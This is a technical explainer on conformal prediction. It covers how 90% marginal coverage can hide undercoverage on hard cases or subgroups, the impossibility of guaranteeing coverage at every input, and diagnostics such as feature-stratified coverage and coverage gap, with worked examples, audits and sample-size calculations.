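# Metrics that reveal undercoverage hidden by easy cases in conformal prediction

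## How a 90% average can hide failures on hard cases

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, usually called a prediction set. The set contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. When the model classifies medical images, the set might hold two or three diagnoses. When it forecasts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, the set is an interval, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. The chosen rate is called the nominal level and is written 1−α, so α = 0.1 means 90%.

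Conformal prediction works with any model, but its main weakness is that the 90% coverage is an average over all cases. A method can reach that average even if its prediction sets often miss the true answer on hard cases, as long as they almost always contain it on easy ones. Statisticians call coverage below the nominal level (here 90%) on some part of the data undercoverage, and coverage above it overcoverage. The overall average doesn't reveal undercoverage, so finding it requires special metrics.

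### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of the technique. The user sets aside a calibration set of labelled data that the model never saw in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the procedure with an image classifier and about 500 calibration images.

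Conformal prediction starts with a score, s(x, y), which is large when answer y fits input x badly according to the model. For a classifier, a simple score is one minus the probability the model assigns to label y. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.7, that label's score is 0.3.

To set the threshold q̂, the user computes the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases, sorts the scores in increasing order, and takes the one at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so q̂ is the 451st smallest score.

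For a new input x, the prediction set then holds every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

The coverage guarantee follows from a counting argument. Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely (independent draws from one distribution satisfy this). The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. It falls at or below the threshold with probability of at least 451/501, or just over 90%. In general,

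$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper bound needs scores without ties. Nothing in the argument depends on the accuracy of the model. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the guarantee would survive even if the scores were random noise. The sets would then be random collections of labels, large enough to hit 90% and otherwise useless.

For classifiers, three ways of building the sets recur throughout the literature:

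- **LAC**, which goes back to *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), keeps every label whose estimated probability clears one calibrated cut-off.
- **APS** (adaptive prediction sets), from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, adds labels from most to least probable until their cumulative probability reaches a calibrated threshold.
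- **RAPS** (regularised adaptive prediction sets), from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, works like APS but adds a penalty to labels far down the ranking, which keeps the sets small.

All three come with the same guarantee, but sets that meet it can differ greatly in size. With one network on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that APS and RAPS both had almost exactly 90% coverage, but the APS sets held 19 labels on average and the RAPS sets held two.

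### Marginal and conditional coverage

The probability in the guarantee is the marginal coverage: the chance that the prediction set contains the true answer, averaged over all inputs. (It also averages over possible calibration sets, so the rate for any one calibration set will be somewhat off the target.) Conditional coverage is the same probability for one given input:

$$p(x) = P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big)$$

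Each test case has a coverage indicator Z, which is 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that Z = 1 at input x is p(x), and marginal coverage is the mean of p(x) over the population. Ideally p(x) would be 90% everywhere, but the guarantee applies only to the mean.

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and that the prediction sets contain the true answer in 98% of the easy cases and 58% of the hard ones. The average coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, exactly the nominal level. In a test set of 1,000 cases, the sets would miss the true answer in 16 of the 800 easy cases and 84 of the 200 hard ones.

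| | Cases | Coverage | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 98% | 16 |
| Hard | 200 | 58% | 84 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

Hard cases have a 42% chance of a miss, about four times the advertised rate, but the bottom row of the table doesn't reveal this.

If a group makes up a share w of the population, its misses cannot exceed the total allowance α, so its coverage cannot fall below 1 − α/w. With α = 0.1, this lower bound is 50% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and zero for one that makes up 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example of the second case, in which the sets always contain the answer for the 90% of people in group A and never for the 10% in group B, and marginal coverage is still 90%. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, apply the same numbers to a clinic where 90% of patients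 are straightforward to diagnose. The sets could fail on all of the other 10%, the patients for whom a doctor most needs a measure of uncertainty.

A correct average can also hide a smaller imbalance. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of a hypothetical predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. He remarks that both groups could object to 5% as a description of their risk.

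### Where the unevenness comes from

A poor model can cause uneven coverage, but coverage can also be uneven with a perfect model. Romano and colleagues trace the problem in LAC-style methods to the use of one probability cut-off for easy and hard cases alike. The 80/20 example can arise with four possible labels and a model that gives their true probabilities. In easy cases the top label has probability 0.98. In hard cases the probabilities are 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. Any cut-off between 0.14 and 0.58 leaves only the top label in every set, which gives 98% coverage on easy cases, 58% on hard cases and 90% overall. Hard cases would need larger sets to reach 90% coverage, but the single cut-off already reaches 90% overall without them.

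Angelopoulos and Bates note that LAC gives the smallest sets on average but tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones. The small average size explains why people use it. Both effects occur because an extra label adds more coverage on an easy or moderately hard case than on a very hard one.

APS was a response to this. In the randomised version that Romano and colleagues define, the scores have the same distribution at every input if the estimated probabilities are correct, so one threshold gives 90% coverage on both easy and hard cases. In their simulation with ten classes, given the true probabilities, APS kept its conditional coverage, while the single cut-off fell well short. Real classifiers only estimate the probabilities, so for them APS guarantees just marginal coverage.

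Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, ran a simulation in which they could calculate p(x) exactly and so see where the misses occurred. They drew 100,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture, a population made of several bell-shaped clouds. One class held 70% of the points and stood apart from the other three, which held 10% each and overlapped. With α at 10%, the standard split conformal method reached 90% coverage on average. Coverage was close to 100% for about 70% of the points, typically those in the large class, but below 90% for the remaining 30%. If coverage on the large class were exactly 100%, the rest would average (0.90 − 0.70)/0.30, or about 67%.

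Cauchois and colleagues also tested a method that lets the threshold vary with the input. It had similar set sizes and the same marginal coverage, but covered the small classes better. So the standard method's failure was avoidable here, and neither average coverage nor average set size would have revealed it. The simulation shows how this failure can happen, but not how common it is in practice, because the small classes were deliberately made easy to confuse with one another. Kaur and colleagues found evidence of a similar pattern on real images, with undercoverage on several large datasets where classifiers were confident and wrong.

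Undercoverage does not always depend on difficulty, though. In an example from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012), every input is equally hard. X and Y are independent standard normal variables, so knowing X does not help predict Y, and the sensible interval for Y is the same everywhere. Suppose we instead use the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the (X, Y) pairs, which is a disc around the origin with a radius of about 2.15. At x = 0, the slice through the disc contains Y about 97% of the time. At x = 2, the slice is much shorter and coverage drops to about 56%, and beyond the edge of the disc it is zero. The undercoverage falls on rare inputs, so a metric computed only on difficult cases would miss it.

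### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

No useful method can guarantee p(x) of at least 90% at every input, whatever the distribution of the data. In 2012, Vovk proved this for inputs that never repeat exactly, such as continuous measurements, as did Lei and Wasserman. In regression, Vovk's result implies that the prediction set at almost every such input has infinite length with probability at least 1−α. In classification, each label must enter the set with probability at least 1−α, so the expected size is at least (1−α) times the number of labels. With 1,000 classes and a 90% level, the sets contain at least 900 labels on average.

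Roughly, the reason is that a sample can miss changes confined to a small enough part of the input range. If a procedure gives short intervals over some range of inputs, we can choose a sliver of that range so thin that a sample of n cases will almost certainly contain no point from it, and move the true answers inside the sliver far away. The sample then looks the same, so the procedure returns the same short intervals, which now miss the true answers inside the sliver. A procedure that is valid for every distribution has to allow for all such changes in advance, and only an unbounded set does so.

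In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) replaced coverage for every input with a weaker requirement, coverage of 1−α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. By the same counting of misses as above, a trivial way to meet this requirement is to lower the overall miss rate to αδ. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, the user would issue 99.5% intervals to everyone. Barber and colleagues proved that no method achieves essentially shorter expected length than this trivial one.

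Coverage can still be guaranteed for groups that the user fixes beforehand, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35 in a medical setting. Each group supplies repeated observations, so the user can calibrate a separate threshold for each. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, describes this group-conditional coverage as perhaps the simplest relaxation. Other approaches add assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method for scores that follow a mixture distribution, and if the data are smooth, conditional coverage is attainable in the limit of large samples. But a guarantee for men under 25 is still an average over that group, which can contain an 80/20 split just as the whole population can.

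### From guarantees to diagnostics

No useful method has a distribution-free coverage guarantee for every input, so users have to measure how close a given method comes to this. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion and argues that the field still lacks a standard way to measure it.

A guarantee applies to a procedure before anyone has seen the data, and it holds for every distribution that meets its assumptions. A diagnostic is an estimate for one set of already calibrated prediction rules, computed by recording Z on labelled test cases that are separate from the calibration set. It can give strong evidence of undercoverage, but by the impossibility results it cannot certify that there is none, since the failure may lie in a small set of inputs that the test set does not contain.

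Duchi's paper includes an identity that makes the limits of diagnostics plain. Conditional coverage equals 1−α at almost every input if and only if

$$E\big[\,w(X)\,(Z-(1-\alpha))\,\big] = 0$$

for every bounded weighting function w. If w equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation states that coverage in that group is exactly nominal. If w equals 1 everywhere, it is the ordinary check of marginal coverage. A diagnostic can try only a limited collection of weighting functions, so whoever designs one has to decide which to try.

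The choice of grouping can determine whether a diagnostic reveals undercoverage. Suppose the cases in the 80/20 example come from two hospitals with the same mix of easy and hard patients. Grouping by hospital gives 90% coverage at both and shows no problem, while grouping the same predictions by difficulty gives 98% on easy cases and 58% on hard ones. Analysts also group by the size of the prediction set or check slices of feature space between parallel planes (worst-slab coverage), and some train a classifier to find the misses without fixed groups.

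The designer must also choose how to summarise the results. In the example, the lowest group coverage is 58%, and the average distance from 90%, with both groups counted equally, is (8 + 32)/2 = 20 percentage points. Weighted by the number of cases, the average distance is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 32 = 12.8 points, but half of that comes from overcoverage on the easy cases, which harms nobody directly. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without its definition, could easily misjudge how serious the problem is.

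Finally, coverage on the calibration set does not test the method, because the threshold was fitted to those cases. Searching the test set for the group with the worst coverage and then reporting that group's coverage from the same cases will exaggerate the failure. Even without a search, a coverage figure from a group with few cases is unreliable.

Because of these choices, we should ask what failures any metric for hidden undercoverage can detect, how noisy it is at realistic sample sizes, and how a method can score well on it without producing useful sets for the hard cases. The last question is easy to neglect. Barber and colleagues describe a regression rule that ignores the input and returns the whole number line with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise. Its conditional coverage is exactly 1−α at every input, so given enough data it would pass any check of coverage by feature,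 even though its sets give the user no information about the answer. Grouping by set size exposes the problem because the empty sets never contain the answer and the infinite ones always do.

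## Coverage by named feature or class

The simplest way to look for hidden undercoverage is to split the test cases by an attribute on record, such as sex, hospital or age band, and compute coverage within each group. If group g contains n_g of the m test cases, its measured coverage is the mean of the coverage indicator Z over those cases:

$$\hat c_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} Z_i$$

### Three summaries of group coverage

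An analyst with many groups usually wants a single number. Feature-stratified coverage (FSC), as Angelopoulos and Bates define it, is the coverage of the worst-off group:

$$\text{FSC} = \min_g \hat c_g$$

The coverage gap (CovGap) is the average distance from the nominal level, with each of the G groups counted equally:

$$\text{CovGap} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} \big|\hat c_g-(1-\alpha)\big|$$

Braun and colleagues also use a weighted version, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

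$$\text{WCovGap} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{m}\,\big|\hat c_g-(1-\alpha)\big|$$

The invented table below compares two methods on the same 1,000 test cases, with a nominal level of 90%.

| Group | Cases | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 93% | 95% |
| B | 250 | 88% | 82% |
| C | 100 | 86% | 82% |
| D | 50 | 72% | 86% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| **FSC** (higher is better) | | 72% | 82% |
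| **CovGap** (lower is better) | | 6.75 points | 6.25 points |
| **Weighted CovGap** (lower is better) | | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |

Under Method 1, the four groups are 3, 2, 4 and 18 points away from 90%. The plain average of these distances is 27/4 = 6.75 points. The weighted average is lower, at 0.60 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.05 × 18 = 3.6 points, because the group with the worst coverage holds only 5% of the cases.

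The metrics rank the two methods differently. Method 2 has a much higher FSC, since no group falls below 82%. But it undercovers group B, a quarter of the population, by 8 points, so its weighted gap is far worse. The two methods have almost the same plain CovGap. FSC is the right choice for protecting every group, however small, but it depends only on the worst group's coverage, so a method with three groups at 72% would get the same FSC as a method with one.

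Both gap metrics also count overcoverage as error. In *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a conservation law for methods that use one threshold for everyone. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the size-weighted overcoverage of some groups exactly balances the size-weighted undercoverage of others. In the table, group A's weighted surplus under Method 1 is 0.60 × 3 = 1.8 points, and the weighted deficits of B, C and D also add up to 1.8. So when overall coverage is exactly nominal, half of the weighted gap is always overcoverage.

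Splitting a group into subgroups cannot raise FSC or lower the weighted gap, because the group's coverage is the average of its subgroups' coverage. A split can move the plain CovGap in either direction. For example, if we split group A into six groups of 100, each with 93% coverage, Method 1's CovGap drops from 6.75 to 4.67 points, even though the predictions are unchanged.

### Equalized coverage

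These metrics measure departures from a requirement called equalized coverage, which Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed as a standard of fair treatment. For a recorded attribute A, such as race, it demands

$$P\big(Y \in C(X,A) \mid A=a\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

They reason that a model's predictions are often more uncertain for some groups than for others, so the intervals for those groups should be wider, rather than equally wide and more likely to miss the true value.

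Romano, Barber and colleagues tested this on a US survey of 15,656 people, using a neural network to predict how much each person used medical services. They averaged the results over 40 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction at the 90% level gave everyone an interval of the same length, 2.91 on a logarithmic scale. It covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. With a separate threshold for each group, which guarantees equalized coverage, coverage was 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people. The intervals became shorter for non-white people (2.74) and longer for white people (3.15).

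They also tried a method that estimates the upper and lower ends of the interval directly, so its length varies with the input. Even with one threshold for everyone, this method covered 90.5% and 89.4% of the two groups. So most of the original gap came from using a fixed length for people whose outcomes were not equally predictable.

Researchers disagree about whether equal coverage is the right goal. Romano, Barber and colleagues defend unequal interval lengths as useful because they show where the model is weak. But Gao and colleagues prove that equal coverage and equal average set size generally cannot both hold when groups differ in difficulty. They also cite experiments with human decision-makers in which equalizing coverage made decisions less fair, while equalizing set size made them fairer. A low FSC therefore shows that one group has more misses, but not what to do about it.

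### Two medical audits

Comparing a model's accuracy across groups can miss undercoverage in some of them. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (2026) examines models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The conformal intervals had overall coverage close to the nominal 90%, but coverage was below 90% for every ancestry label likely to include Black patients. The shortfall was 20 to 30 percentage points in the smallest of these labels, though estimates for small groups are also the least certain. Despite this undercoverage, the models predicted the average dose about as well for Black patients as for others.

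Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease biomarkers in two cohorts of 400 and 658 people. For each attribute with a known direction of risk, they named the highest-risk group before looking at coverage, which avoids exaggerating undercoverage by searching for the worst group afterwards. With two forecasting models and two nominal coverage levels, this gave 68 combinations. They report undercoverage of more than one percentage point in 57.

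The 57 failures must include some from a second method, which calibrates a separate band for each group, although the paper's abstract attributes them all to the standard band, which uses one threshold for all patients. In the detailed results for the smaller cohort, the standard band passed 12 of 18 checks with one of the models, which is more than the 11 of 68 combinations counted as having no failure.

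A single band for all patients is too narrow for a group whose forecast errors are often extreme. At the 90% level, it covered 82.5% of visits by patients with the most severe dementia scores. Separate bands for each group fail when a group has too few calibration patients. The standard conformal rule would then return an infinite band, so Zhong and colleagues used the group's largest calibration error instead. With n calibration patients, the resulting band covers a new patient with probability n/(n+1), or 80% for n = 4. For people with two copies of the main risk gene, separate bands at the 95% level covered only 58% of visits, while the single band covered 96%.

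The audit also shows that averaging across groups can hide failures a second time. Under the single band, the average shortfall was 6.1 points for groups defined by clinical risk and 0.0 for demographic groups. The demographic average was zero because surpluses in some groups cancelled shortfalls of about 5 points for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points for people with little education. CovGap takes absolute values to prevent this cancellation.

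### Failures that single attributes miss

Grouping by an attribute reveals undercoverage when the failures are concentrated in particular groups. Otherwise, every group can have 90% coverage while the hard cases within each group have low coverage, as with the two hospitals in the previous section.

Failures can also sit where two attributes meet. Suppose we check 1,000 patients by sex and by age:

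| | Under 60 | 60 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 485 of 550 (88%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 675 of 750 (90%) |
| Women | 190 of 200 (95%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| Both sexes | 675 of 750 (90%) | 225 of 250 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

FSC is 90% and CovGap is zero whether we group by sex or by age. Only the four-way split by both shows that the prediction sets miss the true answer for 30% of older women, who have ten more misses than they would at 90% coverage. Because coverage is 90% for each sex and each age group, older men and younger women must each have ten fewer misses, and younger men ten more. There are 550 younger men, so ten extra misses lower their coverage by less than two points.

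Checking every intersection is a possible remedy, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 intersections, most of which will contain very few test cases. Small groups make coverage estimates noisy, which biases the minimum downwards, so a low FSC over many intersections may be due to chance.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, measured coverage for 12 combinations of race and education. They used answers from 4,591 people in a Pew Research Center survey to predict, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative each person expected the impact of AI to be. Over 100 random splits, their best model had overall coverage of 90.5%. Within a single split, the best-covered and worst-covered groups differed by 13.5 points on average. When they averaged each group's coverage over all the splits,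 the range was only 5.6 points, from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education. Much of the 13.5-point gap was therefore variation from split to split, and the remaining undercoverage looks real but modest.

Setting a separate threshold for each of the 12 groups raised coverage for Black college graduates to 92.5%, but it widened the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points. Rafe and Das attribute the wider gap partly to small calibration groups, some with only 32 people, whose thresholds varied widely from one split to the next.

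Undercoverage is harder to detect when it depends on an attribute that nobody recorded. If a scanner's software version affects coverage but is missing from the data, tables by age, sex or hospital may not reveal the effect. Some analysts group the inputs with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, but clustering can only use information that the inputs contain. Privacy or discrimination law can also prevent analysts from checking coverage by group. Romano, Barber and colleagues note that legislation sometimes bars decision-makers from knowing or using a protected attribute, even though they may need it to check that treatment is fair.

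### Coverage by true class

In classification, analysts often group test cases by the correct label instead of by a feature of the input. Class-conditional coverage requires that

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y=y\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) motivate *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* with the example of a system that reads head CT scans. The system's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but only because they list common, fairly benign conditions. They never include intracranial haemorrhage, which is rare and can be fatal.

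Their results on ImageNet show that large differences in coverage between classes also occur in practice. Standard conformal prediction sets contained the true label 89.8% of the time overall, but 99.2% of the time when that label was "flamingo" and only 50.8% when it was "water jug".

Ding and colleagues used CovGap over classes as their main metric and compared three ways of calibrating on four image datasets, which had between 100 and 1,000 classes. The first was a single threshold for all classes and the second a separate threshold for each class. The third, their own proposal, clusters classes with similar score distributions and calibrates one threshold per cluster. They varied the average number of calibration images per class from 10 to 150 and repeated each experiment ten times. Some of their ImageNet results were as follows:

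| Method | CovGap, 10 images per class | Labels per set | CovGap, 75 images per class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC, one threshold | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| LAC, threshold per class | 7.7 | 354.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| LAC, threshold per cluster | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| APS, one threshold | 2.6 | 25.9 | 2.6 | 25.7 |

With 10 images per class, separate thresholds have the worst CovGap, even though they are the only option in the table that guarantees class-conditional coverage. At the 90% level, a class with fewer than nine calibration images gets an infinite threshold, so its label enters every prediction set, which explains the 354 labels per set. Part of the 7.7-point gap is therefore overcoverage, since these classes have 100% coverage, 10 points above the nominal level. Thresholds based on only ten or so images also vary a lot, which leaves some classes undercovered. Ding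 and colleagues report that, in general, CovGap behaved much like the share of classes at least 10 points below the nominal level.

The APS row shows why CovGap should be reported with set size. APS halves the CovGap of single-threshold LAC, but its sets contain about 26 labels instead of two.

### Why class coverage answers a different question

Conditional coverage, p(x), is the coverage among cases with the same features x. Class-conditional coverage instead groups cases by their true label, which is unknown at prediction time. A method can have perfect conditional coverage and still cover none of the cases in some class.

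Suppose 10% of patients have a disease that leaves no trace in the recorded features. A method that returns the set {healthy} for everyone has exactly 90% coverage at every input, so its conditional coverage is perfect. Its coverage is zero among patients with the disease. This would matter a great deal to a doctor, but it isn't evidence that coverage varies with the input.

The same thing happens in regression. Braun and colleagues give the example of an outcome that follows a standard normal distribution whatever the input. The central 90% interval runs from about −1.64 to 1.64 and is valid at every input. But if an analyst groups the extreme outcomes that fall outside this interval, coverage in that group is zero by construction. This caution applies to any grouping that uses the true answer, including bins based on the model's ranking of it.

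In *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) propose that protected groups should have equal coverage among people with the same true outcome. They find that this criterion is generally incompatible with equalized coverage, so auditors have to specify which of the two they are testing.

Coverage by class can also miss undercoverage on hard images. If every class contains the same mix of easy and hard images, all classes can have 90% coverage while the hard images have 58%.

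The distinction matters less when the input fully determines the label. For example, a clear photograph of a dog always has the label "dog", so the class is a property of the image, and low coverage for dogs is undercoverage on a definite group of inputs. Ding and colleagues add that conditional coverage is hard to interpret in this setting. Because the label has no randomness left, p(x) is 1 if the given set contains it and 0 if it doesn't. They consider class-conditional coverage the more natural target.

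### An audit of vision-language models

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) applied class-conditional metrics to the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families of vision-language models. These models classify an image by matching it to short text descriptions of the candidate classes, without training on that task. Sharma and Dutta calibrated APS for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested it on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of the same 1,000 classes.

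Overall coverage was about 86% for all three families, but coverage in the worst class was zero. Even if every class had exactly 90% coverage, the lowest of 1,000 estimates would be well below 90% by chance, so Sharma and Dutta simulated that case. In 97.5% of the simulations, no class fell below 70%. In the real results, 10–12% of classes fell below 70%, which is too many to attribute to chance or to one unlucky class.

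The images that the models classified correctly kept average coverage high. The prediction sets contained the true label for 97–99% of these images, but for only 65–75% of the images that the models misclassified. Coverage was therefore lowest in the classes whose sketches the models misclassified most often. A class's accuracy or coverage on photographs barely predicted its coverage on sketches, with correlations of at most 0.19, so an audit on the original photographs would not have identified the classes at risk.

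Moving from photographs to sketches breaks the exchangeability assumption behind the conformal guarantee, and overall coverage was already 4 points short. A second test, on photographs of 196 types of car, gives cleaner evidence that a correct average can hide failures, because its calibration and test images came from the same source. CLIP had 90% coverage overall but 18% in the worst class, against a simulated floor of 56%. OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which were much more accurate on this task, had worst-class coverage of 41% and 52%, and fewer than 1% of their classes fell below the floor.

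Sharma and Dutta also tried to fix the failures on sketches. With CLIP, a method that realigns the scores using unlabelled sketches raised overall coverage to 90% and cut the average undercoverage per class from 6.8 to 3.7 points. Coverage in the worst class was still zero, which the average over classes does not show. Raising the nominal level to 99.9% increased worst-class coverage to only 31%, with an average of 453 labels per set. Calibrating each class separately on labelled sketches worked best, raising worst-class coverage to 75% with an average of 39 labels per set. This method requires labelled examples of every class from the new setting, and with 15 per class, worst-class coverage reached only about 53%.

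## How many cases a group needs

The measured coverage of a small group can be several points off through luck alone. Suppose the threshold is fixed and the analyst draws n_g independent test cases from a group whose true coverage is c. The number of covered cases then follows a binomial distribution, like heads in a series of coin tosses, and measured coverage has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{n_g}}$$

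If a group's true coverage is 90%, the standard error of its measured coverage is 4.2 percentage points with 50 cases and 1.5 points with 400. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, notes that reused calibration cases do not give binomial counts, so the formula applies only to separate test data. The cases must also be independent, because fifty clinic visits by ten patients give less information than one visit each by fifty patients. Neighbouring steps in a data stream raise the same problem.

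### Exact intervals

The common rule of thumb for a 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, fails when coverage is close to 100%. If the prediction sets cover ten cases out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero, although ten cases cannot establish perfect coverage.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If k of n cases are covered, its lower limit is the true coverage at which k or more covered cases would occur with probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true coverage at which k or fewer would occur with the same probability. The interval runs from 69% to 100% for 10 covered cases out of 10, from 66.3% to just under 90% for 40 out of 50, and from about 76% to 84% for 320 out of 400.

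Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, prefer this interval for conformal test sets because the coverage levels of interest are close to one. Because counts are whole numbers, the interval is wider than it needs to be and usually contains the true value somewhat more than 95% of the time.

### Detecting a shortfall

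A one-sided 5% test flags a group if it has so many misses that a count at least that high would occur no more than 5% of the time at 90% coverage. The test's power is the chance that it flags a group whose coverage really is lower. For 80% power against a true coverage of c, the usual approximation for the number of cases is

$$n_g \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}+0.842\sqrt{c\,(1-c)}}{0.9-c}\right)^2$$

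At c = 0.80 this gives ((0.494 + 0.337)/0.10)², or about 70 cases. At c = 0.85 it gives about 250, since a shortfall half as large needs nearly four times the data. An exact binomial test needs slightly more. To detect a fall to 80%, it needs 78 cases, and it flags the group at 13 or more misses. Severe failures take far fewer cases to detect. A dozen would be enough for the hard cases in the opening example, whose coverage was 58%.

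The next table gives the power of the exact test for several group sizes.

| Cases in group | Standard error at 90% | Misses that trigger a flag | Power if coverage is 85% | Power if coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 10 | 21% | 56% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 16 | 43% | 87% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 28 | 68% | 99% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 51 | 91% | over 99% |

With 50 cases, a group with 85% coverage passes the test about four times out of five, so a pass is weak evidence that the group's coverage is adequate. An analyst who wants positive evidence has to make coverage of 85% or less the null hypothesis and try to reject it. If the group's true coverage is 90%, this takes about 280 cases for 80% power.

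### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

These calculations apply to one group chosen beforehand. Feature-stratified coverage (FSC) takes the lowest of many groups' estimates, which tends to be low partly by chance.

Suppose there are 20 groups of 50 cases, all with a true coverage of exactly 90%. The chance that a particular group has ten or more misses, and so a measured coverage of 80% or less, is 2.45%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

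$$1-(1-0.0245)^{20} \approx 0.39$$

The expected FSC is 81.5%, even though no group is actually undercovered. With 400 cases per group, it would be about 87%. If the groups differ in size, the smallest are the most likely to have the lowest measured coverage.

The coverage gap (CovGap) is also biased, because it counts both chance surpluses and chance deficits as error. In the same example, its expected value is 3.3 points when it should be zero. This bias is about 0.8 times the standard error for groups of reasonable size, and it is much larger in tiny groups. Kaur and colleagues compute CovGap over every bin that contains at least one case. A bin with a single case has a measured coverage of 100% or 0%, so it is 10 or 90 points from the nominal 90%, with an average distance of 18 points under perfect coverage.

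Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this is a general problem with summaries of differences between groups. For average absolute deviations, they prove it with Jensen's inequality, because the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. They also simulated six common summaries, including the gap between the best and worst groups, with 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An audit could therefore report larger disparities by language than by age just because the data contain more languages than age bands.

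Braun and colleagues measured prediction sets with exactly 90% coverage at every input, using 1,500 test points grouped by clustering. FSC was 88.1% and CovGap was 1.4 points. Five groups of 300 cases would give almost the same values by chance. Ordinary conformal sets on the same data had an FSC of 86.8% and a CovGap of 1.6 points, although their conditional coverage differed from 90% by 9.8 points on average. Averaging within clusters hid nearly all of this failure, and much of the 1.6-point gap that remained was noise.

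Noise also affects rankings of methods. *Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2026) compares methods by the mean squared distance between conditional coverage and the nominal level, estimated from clusters of test cases. On a bike-rental dataset, its basic method scored 0.0009 and an older one 0.0010, but the standard deviations across 20 runs were 0.0004 and 0.0005, so a single run could easily have reversed their order. If we divided the test set of about 3,500 cases into 20 equal groups, sampling noise alone would add about 0.0005 to this metric.

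### Corrections for a fixed list of groups

Several corrections are available when the analyst lists the groups before seeing the results. They do not cover groups chosen afterwards, and they cover a search over thousands of slabs of feature space only if they account for the whole search.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of groups. With 20 groups, each is tested at 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the groups overlap. But a group of 50 then needs 13 misses instead of ten to be flagged, so the chance of detecting a true coverage of 80% falls from 56% to 19%. The group size required for 80% power roughly doubles, to about 140 cases to detect a fall in coverage to 80% and 520 to detect a fall to 85%.

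Holm's method starts with the group that has the strongest evidence against it and applies the same 0.25% limit. If that group fails, the next is tested at 5%/19, the one after that at 5%/18, and so on. This never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false alarms, but the gain is often small. In our example, 12 misses would be enough to flag a group only after five other groups had failed.

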